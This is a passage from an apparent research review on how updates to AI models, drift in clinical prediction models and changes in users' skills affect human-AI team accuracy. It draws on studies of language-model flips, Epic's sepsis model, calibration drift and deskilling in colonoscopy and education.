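| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 | 29.1% (−0.6) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 20.0% (+23.6) | 10.1% (+2.2) |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | 28.3% (+1.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 55.2% (+1.8) | 14.0% (+9.4) |
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | 27.4% (+8.2) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 6.1% (+19.6) | 11.7% (+8.5) |
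| Gemma 1.1 → Gemma 2 | 24.7% (+14.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) | 17.7% (+32.0) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

A large gain in accuracy does not guarantee compatibility. Gemma 2 scored 14 points higher than Gemma 1.1 on the multiple-choice questions, but incorrectly answered a quarter of the questions that Gemma 1.1 had got right. All five updates lost between 25% and 29% of the old model's correct answers on these questions, so the type of task made more difference than the size of the gain.

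Lucky guesses probably explain part of this. The models had to answer the multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning, and the old versions got only 28% to 42% of them right. Answers the old model gave with low confidence were much more likely to flip. In mathematics and programming, however, low confidence was a weaker predictor, and on some updates no better than chance. Negative flips there are therefore not simply cases that were hard for the old model.

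These models are small (7 to 9 billion parameters), the newest dates from April 2025, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. The comparison by Yu and colleagues runs to September 2026 but covers only the smaller commercial models. Flip rates for the largest current models would have to be low on any benchmark they almost solve, because a model that makes few errors overall can introduce only a few new ones. Their flip rate on harder work is an open question.

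Sheng and Lu also tested whether a system could avoid flips by sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three examples they report, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points. The old model gets some requests right that the new one would have got wrong, but the reverse also happens. They chose the risk signal for each example after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse. Like any mixture of models, such a system has no single error boundary for users to learn.

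### Compatibility training for language models

Developers who adapt an open language model to their own task have more options than API customers. They usually leave the base model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights. When a new base model comes out, they have to train a new adapter, which can introduce flips even if they follow the same procedure.

In *MUSCLE*, an Apple project, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured these flips and developed a way to reduce them. They first train an ordinary adapter for the new base model, then continue training it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They pull the adapter towards the ordinary new version where it predicts the right next token, and towards the old version where it doesn't. This lets the old model's knowledge fill gaps in the new model's without overriding what the new model does well.

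| Update | Task | Accuracy, old → new | Accuracy with MUSCLE | Negative flips (share of all cases), without → with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 → Llama 2 | Choosing how a text continues | 72.7% → 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% → 6.1% |
| Llama 1 → Llama 2 | School maths | 24.5% → 33.1% | 36.7% | 8.5% → 7.6% |
| Phi 1.5 → Phi 2 | School maths | 30.0% → 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% → 4.2% |
| Phi 1 → Phi 1.5 | School maths | 3.4% → 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% → 2.0% |

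In the first row, the ordinary update barely changed accuracy, because it turned one answer in ten from right to wrong and corrected about as many. MUSCLE removed 40% of these negative flips and its accuracy also rose, so here greater compatibility did not require lower accuracy. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines knowledge from both models, though the additional training may account for some of the gain.

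In the last row, MUSCLE lowered accuracy by three points and prevented almost no negative flips. Phi 1 solved so few problems that its successor could learn little from it. The choice of denominator also matters a lot here, since negative flips make up only 2% of all cases but 59% of the problems that Phi 1 got right.

### Flips in free text

A summary or a letter has no single right answer, so researchers have to decide what counts as a flip. Echterhoff and colleagues scored summaries of dialogues by how many words they shared with a reference summary, a measure called ROUGE-1. They counted a negative flip whenever the new model's summary scored even slightly lower than the old model's.

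By this definition, 49% of summaries got worse from Llama 1 to Llama 2, although the average score rose from 32.1 to 32.3. Two equally good models that word their summaries differently would produce about the same percentage, since each would score higher roughly half the time. The 49% therefore cannot be compared with a 10% flip rate on multiple-choice questions.

The size of the drop, which Echterhoff and colleagues report separately, is more informative, but even a large drop may only mean that the new summary uses different words from the reference. For a user, a flip would be a change that makes the text unfit for its purpose, such as leaving the appointment time out of a phone call summary. A developer could test for this directly by listing what each text must contain and counting the requirements that only the old version met. Using another language model as the judge is quicker,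 but Yu and colleagues' results show that the judge's standards can shift when it is updated.

Negative flips also leave out cases where both versions are wrong but in different ways. Echterhoff and colleagues count these cases in a separate measure because users may have learned to cope with the old model's mistakes. A programmer who knows that her assistant always leaves files open can add the missing line out of habit. If the new version closes the file but writes to the wrong one, the answer is still wrong, but her usual correction no longer fixes it.

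### Retraining a clinical model

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, examined updates like those a clinic might make every few months. They used about 11,300 weekly glucose-monitor records from four public US datasets, covering 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. A model predicted whether a week would be high-risk, meaning it would include more than three episodes of very high blood sugar lasting at least three hours each.

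The researchers divided each dataset's patients into six groups by date and simulated a series of updates. At each step, they compared four strategies: keeping the first model, retraining on the latest group only, retraining on a random sample of all earlier patients, and retraining on all of them. They also trained many copies of each model on random resamples of its training data. When these copies disagree about a patient, the prediction depends partly on chance. The researchers call this arbitrariness.

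| Strategy | Area under the ROC curve | Arbitrariness | Gap between sexes | Gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Latest group only | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Random sample | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| All earlier patients | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The first two columns come from the comparison by sex, and the other comparisons gave similar values. Each gap is the difference between groups in the share of high-risk weeks that the model catches.

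Retraining on all earlier patients gave the best and least arbitrary predictions, though none of the models was strong. Retraining on the latest patients alone was no better than leaving the model unchanged. Bilionis and colleagues write that retraining on only the latest patients consistently widened the gaps between groups of patients. Their averages support this for age but not for sex, where it produced the smallest gap of the four strategies.

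Between one update and the next, 0% to 7% of predictions changed. These figures include changes from wrong to right, so they are not rates of negative flips. The researchers also counted patients whose prediction was unstable, which in practice meant that it changed at least once over the whole series. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, and 5.2% of girls and 4.2% of boys. Some of these differences are tiny. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between girls and boys would be about two children out of 496.

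Arbitrariness affected more patients, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. One criterion classes a patient as unstable if agreement between the copies ever falls below 75%. The average share of such patients is 31.9% in the text, but the values in the table of subgroups are between 9% and 17%. Even the lower values are well above the share of patients whose prediction changed, so a clinic that counted only changed predictions would miss many patients for whom another round of training could easily have given a different answer.

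No doctors or families took part, so the study cannot tell us whether anyone would have noticed the changes or acted on them.

### Why flip rates do not predict harm to a team

A flip in one part of a system does not always change the final result. *RAGFlip* (2026) studied systems in which a retriever finds relevant passages and a language model uses them to answer questions. It replaced an older retriever with each of three newer ones and examined the questions for which the old retriever had found a relevant passage and the new one had not. Only 15% to 21% of these failures turned a correct final answer into a wrong one. In nearly all the other cases, the language model had already been wrong with the old passages. Of the 79 answers across the three retrievers that had been right with the old passages, 76 became wrong.

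As in the readmission example, new errors do immediate harm only where the user follows the AI, and a benchmark does not measure where that happens. It also gives each test question equal weight, but in the user's work one kind of case may come up every day and another once a year, and some mistakes do far more harm than others.

The harm from negative flips also depends on whether they follow a pattern the user can spot. Suppose an update causes 50 negative flips per 1,000 invoices. The user has been following the AI on all of them, and she is right 85% of the time when she works an invoice out herself. If the AI now fails on every foreign-currency invoice and no others, she makes 50 additional errors per 1,000 invoices until she spots the pattern. She then handles the foreign-currency invoices herself, and the additional errors fall to 7.5 per 1,000. If the flips are scattered at random,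 she keeps making 50 additional errors per 1,000 for as long as she follows that version.

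## Deployed systems whose inputs drifted

A model that nobody updates can still become less accurate, because the cases it receives change. Medicine has the best records of this. Hospitals keep both a model's input data and the patients' later outcomes, so researchers can check predictions years afterwards.

### Causes of drift in clinics

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, group the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* documents cases of each:

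- **Technology.** Nestor and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the data software changed from CareVue to MetaVision, because the two programs record even identical measurements slightly differently. After the researchers adjusted the inputs, the model worked with both.
- **Population and setting.** Pate and colleagues found that a model's predictions of cardiovascular disease drifted away from the actual risk over the years. The best explanation was that more people were taking statins, which lower cholesterol.
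- **Behaviour.** US public health insurers introduced new billing codes for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Gohil and colleagues found that recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight, while the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell.

A doctor can notice some of these changes more easily than others. She knows which of her patients take statins and can allow for it, but she cannot see at the bedside that new software stores a measurement differently, so the resulting errors will look random to her. Patients may have been no sicker after the billing codes changed, but a model trained on the old codes would seem to miss many cases, even if it was as useful to the doctor as ever.

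Clinicians' behaviour is often an input too. Finlayson and colleagues cite research by Agniel and colleagues, who found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result. An order in the middle of the night may mean somebody is worried. If a hospital starts ordering the test routinely for every patient, the model may rate them all as higher-risk.

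### The Epic sepsis model before the pandemic

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a model that warns of sepsis. Its training data came from three health systems and dated from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic and University of Colorado Health reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

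*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of only 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis.

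Doctors learned little from most of those 843 alerts, because they gave antibiotics in time anyway. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. That is one in 38 of the hospitalisations with an alert, the most important figure for the team.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may have causes other than drift. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. Without the same measure at two points in time, nobody can tell whether a model got worse or was never as good as its developer reported. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside evaluations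 of the first version.

Later research suggested that much of the model's accuracy depended on what doctors had already done. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. A warning adds little if the doctor already suspects sepsis, but it may still increase her trust in the model, as agreement between person and model did in Lu and Yin's experiments.

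### What happened when COVID-19 arrived

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the Epic model's alerts in four health systems before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table shows daily figures for selected weeks.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts | Patients with an alert |
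|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%, from about 40 to 57 per hospital per day. The percentage rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which left fewer patients who were sicker on average. But even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the percentage only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from at least 410 additional alerts a day.

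The number of alerts also lagged behind the change. One week after the first case, it was still slightly below its earlier level, although the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise.

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues report no pause at the other three health systems.

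Accounts differ on whether the additional alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that turned the model off, call them spurious and explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. Wong, Cao and colleagues are more cautious because they did not measure accuracy. More than a quarter of COVID-19 patients in hospital during the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care, so some of the alerts may have been correct. Even a correct alert might have been little use, since many hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis.

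Staff noticed this drift because it interrupted them. If the pandemic had instead made the model miss more cases, the nurses would have received fewer alerts and had no similar reason to complain.

### The second version

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the new version combines many decision trees, uses a clinical definition of sepsis and is trained on each hospital's own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 ran silently. The researchers compared the two versions with each one's threshold set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

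| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of encounters with an alert that involved sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The ranges show differences between health systems, and version 2 did better in all four. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture (0.80 to 0.90). Its correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the health system. Version 2 therefore seems more likely to flag sepsis that doctors don't already suspect. But most alerts are still false, and the comparison leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases.

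Better overall figures do not show whether the update was compatible. Each version missed 40% of the sepsis cases. The published ranges are consistent with version 2 having lost none of version 1's correct warnings, if both caught the same cases, or two-thirds of them, if all of version 2's misses were cases that version 1 caught.

Local training also makes the same score mean different things at different hospitals. Version 2 caught 60% of cases at a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 30 would be well above the threshold in Michigan but below it at Emory. Hatherley calls such differences between copies of a system synchronic variation. A doctor who moves between the two hospitals has to relearn the tool, even though neither hospital has updated it.

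Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the update, version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Calibration drift

The area under the ROC curve measures discrimination, or how well a model ranks patients by risk, but not calibration, or how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 10% each, about ten of them will have the event. Doubling every predicted risk would leave the ranking unchanged, but a doctor who treats everyone above 10% would then treat many people unnecessarily.

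*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes two long-run studies in which calibration drifted but discrimination did not. One used data from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011 to study EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery.

| | Start of period | End of period |
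|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed death rate | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted ÷ observed | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The area under the ROC curve stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline. Predicted risk rose while deaths fell, probably because patients were older and more of them had recently had heart attacks, which raises the predicted risk, while surgery and aftercare had improved. Better care may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients.

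A surgeon can learn to correct for a risk score that is consistently too high, but if she keeps correcting after someone fixes the model, she will underestimate the risk. Suppose she has learned to divide EuroSCORE's predictions by 2.7, so she reads 8% as 3%. If a recalibrated version shows 3% for the same patient and she still divides by 2.7, she will estimate the risk at 1.1%.

The other study followed models that predict acute kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. Researchers developed the models on 2003 admissions and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The area under the ROC curve stayed at about 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

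### Why some models drift more than others

*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven types of model that predicted kidney injury and death within 30 days for veterans admitted to hospital. All lost calibration over time, but random forests (which average many decision trees) and neural networks lost less than most regression models. This is probably because flexible models can fit each kind of patient separately, so a change in the mix of patients affects their calibration less.

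For example, if half of a hospital's patients have a 1% risk and half have a 9% risk, a simple model that cannot separate the two groups predicts 5% for everyone, while a flexible model predicts 1% for the first group and 9% for the second.

| | Actual average risk | Simple model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Low-risk patients rise to three-quarters | 3% | 5% | 3% |
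| Original mix, but the 9% risk falls to 5% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

The flexible model stays accurate under covariate shift because both of its predictions are still right. It has no such advantage under concept drift, when the risk itself changes. In the veterans' data, the mortality results fit the covariate-shift pattern, with random forests, neural networks and one form of penalised regression less sensitive to changes in case mix. The kidney-injury models' performance diverged when the links between predictors and outcomes changed.

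Flexible models do not always hold up better than simpler ones. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (2025), a review, cites a readmission study by Iwagami and colleagues in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated on later patients, while random forests and boosted trees predicted risks that were somewhat too extreme. Overfitting can cause the same error without any drift, because a flexible model may fit chance patterns in its training data. Which type holds up longer therefore depends on what changes and how much data the developer had.

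Calibration drift does not always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found signs of drift in models for delirium and sepsis, but no loss of clinical usefulness on a measure that weighs correct warnings against false ones. For example, a doctor who acts on every risk above 10% will make the same decision whether the model shows 30% or 40%.

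### When acting on a warning spoils the evaluation

As in the readmission example, a useful warning can look like a false alarm afterwards because the doctor treats the patient, who then stays well. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. The more infections the drugs prevent, the less accurate the model appears.

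Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop kidney injury without extra care, and misses another 20 who develop it. The table shows what the records would contain if doctors treated everyone the model flagged.

| Injuries prevented among flagged patients | Recorded injuries among flagged patients | Warnings that look correct | Injuries the model seems to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
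| None | 40 | 40% | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Half | 20 | 20% | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Three-quarters | 10 | 10% | 10 of 30 (33%) |

The model's warnings are equally good in every row. An evaluator who saw only the last two columns would conclude that the model had drifted, and might switch it off or retrain it on records in which the patients it helped look safe.

Warnings may well have such effects. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), which pooled 18 studies on deaths, found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system in place. One model can also affect another's data. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises a simulation using data from 130,000 critical-care admissions, in which models predicting death and kidney injury could impair each other's performance as well as their own. For example,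 doctors who respond to a kidney warning change the treatments and test results that a mortality model uses. The size of such effects in a simulation depends on how the researchers assume doctors will respond.

Acting on a prediction can also make a harmful model look accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) illustrates this with a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves an artificial-lung machine for patients with at least 10%. Without the machine the patient dies, as predicted, and retraining on such cases lowers the next patient's predicted chance further. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows when a model can do harm and still discriminate well after deployment, and that worse discrimination may indicate that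 the model is helping.

Doctors' reactions can also distort the definition of the outcome. In the validation of Epic's version 2, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore help make its own prediction count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. It would also have favoured version 2 over version 1, whose scores no doctor saw. A large distortion is less likely because the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch and clinicians had already been receiving alerts from version 1.

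These effects make evidence of drift harder to interpret. Overestimated risks and falling event rates could mean that the patients have changed, that care has improved, or that doctors are acting successfully on the model. The results from the veterans' hospital models are easier to interpret because researchers built the models for a retrospective comparison, so no doctor was acting on their predictions. For a model in use, the hospital could withhold its output for a random group of patients and compare them with the rest. But this becomes harder to justify once staff depend on the model, because the patients without it may get worse care.

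### What is known about clinicians' decisions

Studies of image-reading tools also mostly measure the model. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (2022) reports that a system's F1 score fell from 0.831 in training settings to 0.653 at a hospital. F1 combines the share of abnormal images the system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training set but 27.9% of the hospital's test set. A system that classified 83.5% of each type of image correctly would score 0.83 with the first mix and 0.74 with the second, so the change in mix could explain about half the fall.

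Many of the abnormal images the system missed showed broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training images. Radiologists could learn to look for these fractures themselves, and their final reports might then be no worse than before. The F1 score does not measure whether they did.

Such losses are common when a model moves to a new site. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which were less accurate on data from elsewhere. But comparing sites does not show how quickly a model deteriorates at one site.

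Few tools get even this much scrutiny once they are in use. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) states that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated, and *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) cites a count in which only about 9% of AI models approved by the US regulator had plans for surveillance after deployment. Data on team performance must be rarer still, because they require more than the correct answer for each case, which any re-evaluation needs. They also require a record of what clinicians decided before and after the inputs shifted, ideally including their judgement before they saw the AI's output.

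The Epic studies come closest to measuring team performance, because they compare alerts with the timing of antibiotics and other orders. Those comparisons show how much a warning could have added, but not whether drift made doctors' decisions worse. For the pandemic, the only evidence about the team is that nurses complained and the hospital paused the alerts.

It is therefore well established that drift makes models less accurate or less well calibrated, but how much it harms the teams that use them is much less certain. If the user's reliance r and her own accuracy stay the same, the formula for team accuracy implies that a fall in the model's accuracy on one kind of case lowers the team's accuracy on those cases by r times as much. A 20-point fall lowers team accuracy by 18 points if clinicians follow the model 90% of the time, and by 2 points if they follow it 10% of the time. The formula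 leaves out the time that false alerts take from other patients, which may have been the greater harm in April 2020.

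## Field studies of how users' skill and habits change

Even when the model and the cases stay the same, the person in a human-AI team may learn where the AI fails, get better at the task, or lose skill and attention because the AI does part of the work. These changes affect different terms of the formula for team accuracy, which sums p × [r × a + (1 − r) × h] over all kinds of case.

| Change in the user | Term | Result with the AI | Result without the AI |
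|---|---|---|---|
| Learns where the AI fails | r rises where the AI is better than she is and falls elsewhere | Better | Same |
| Learns the task from the AI | h rises | Better on cases she decides herself | Better |
| Loses unaided skill or attention | h falls | Worse on cases she decides herself | Worse |

Better reliance on the AI and better skill both raise the team's score, so researchers can tell them apart only by testing people without the AI. Few field studies do this. Several of those that do come from colonoscopy, where many hospitals record each doctor's detection rate and some doctors use the AI for only part of their work.

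### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

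*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of four Polish centres that introduced such software in November and December 2021. From then on, the software was switched on only on randomly chosen days, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre while doctors got used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

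The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

Other measures changed less clearly. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at 0.06 per examination. Any additional adenomas the doctors missed may have been mainly small ones, but advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to settle that.

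### Other explanations for the fall

The random schedule decided only whether the AI was on or off after its introduction, so the comparison of before with after is not randomised. Poland also suspended its screening programme at about the same time, on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI's introduction to 1,382 after it, counting those with and without AI.

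Budzyń and colleagues list this increase as a possible cause of the fall. The doctors may not have been much busier, however, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and the earlier figure would leave out the screening examinations that these replaced. A change in the kind of patient is at least as plausible an explanation as a heavier workload. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined.

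The examinations with AI provide a partial check. Their detection rate was 25.3% (186 of 734), also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. In a randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. Something therefore seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI. This could have happened if patients had fewer adenomas or if doctors searched less carefully in all examinations.

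Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. An unusually high figure over three months tends to be followed by a lower one even if nobody's skill has changed.

The researchers have become more cautious about their result. Budzyń and Romańczyk first told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". In December 2025, replying to letters in the journal, they and a colleague called the work hypothesis-generating. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI, and it suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation for the drop.

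In one of the letters, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the fall differently. They suggest that doctors who can count on the AI to spot polyps may shift their effort to other parts of the job, such as inspecting the whole bowel and deciding what a growth is, which they call skill reallocation. In the formula, h would fall for spotting polyps and might rise for another task, but the adenoma detection rate would show only the fall.

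Budzyń and colleagues assume that doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the AI. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less while detection software was running. It matters whether this explanation is right, because a doctor who has only stopped concentrating could probably recover faster than one who can no longer recognise a flat, pale growth.

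### Results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because the national registry records this and it needs no laboratory result. The table compares their results with the Polish ones.

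| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues find neither a lasting gain nor a loss afterwards, once they allow for which doctors did the examinations. The group's unadjusted rate was higher in the last phase than in the first, mostly because the mix of doctors changed. Three doctors who had started with below-average rates did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. Even if every doctor had kept their first-phase rate, the group's rate in the last phase would have been 35.8%.

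The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower in the last phase than in the first, with a 95% interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller loss is still possible.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. For the experienced Norwegians, the last phase fell about four months after the AI phase on average. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have lost much skill, because the AI had not improved their detection and they may have paid it little attention.

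*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the Polish study in this respect. A Japanese hospital put detection software in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, so assisted and unaided examinations took place over the same period. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the hospital introduced the software got better at unaided detection, and the others stayed about the same.

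Over three years, doctors could improve enough through practice to hide a loss of skill caused by the AI. The same is true of the Norwegian trainees, who took part for about two years. Neither study had a comparison group of similar doctors who never used the AI, so neither can show what would have happened without it.

### Pupils with two kinds of AI tutor

Experienced doctors can lose a skill, and *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* reserves the word "deskilling" for this loss. Learners instead risk never acquiring the skill.

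Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in a field experiment, published in 2025, with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that about fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum. A control group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group used GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4 and worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4. It included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

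All pupils then took an exam without AI. The table sets the control group's scores at 100 and uses the percentages from The Machine Herald's (2026) summary of the study.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | about 100 |

GPT Base raised the practice score, which measures the team, and lowered the exam score, which measures h. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils relied on it to get through the exercises without learning how to do them. GPT Tutor prevented this harm. Its users scored more than twice as high in practice as pupils with textbooks but learned no more than they did. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much both groups learned.

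The experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study, because the researchers assigned pupils to the three groups at random. But GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in more than one way, so the results do not show whether the hints or the teachers' input made the difference. Four sessions also reveal little about pupils who use a tutor for years, who may learn to use it better or come to depend on it more. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did in 2023, so an unrestricted tutor would probably raise practice scores further today and give pupils even less reason to work out answers themselves.

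### Customer-support agents during outages

The best evidence that people can learn from an AI and keep what they learned comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers, which agents could use or ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still without it. The data are from 2020 and 2021, according to the index Empirical Economics of AI, so the assistant was much weaker than current ones.

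With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. According to the formula, this drop could occur without any loss of skill if experts followed the assistant more often when their own replies would have been better.

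Software faults occasionally cut off the recommendations without warning, so agents could not have prepared for the outages. During them, agents who had been using the assistant were still more productive than before they first received it. This suggests that h had risen and that the agents had learned something they could use without the assistant.

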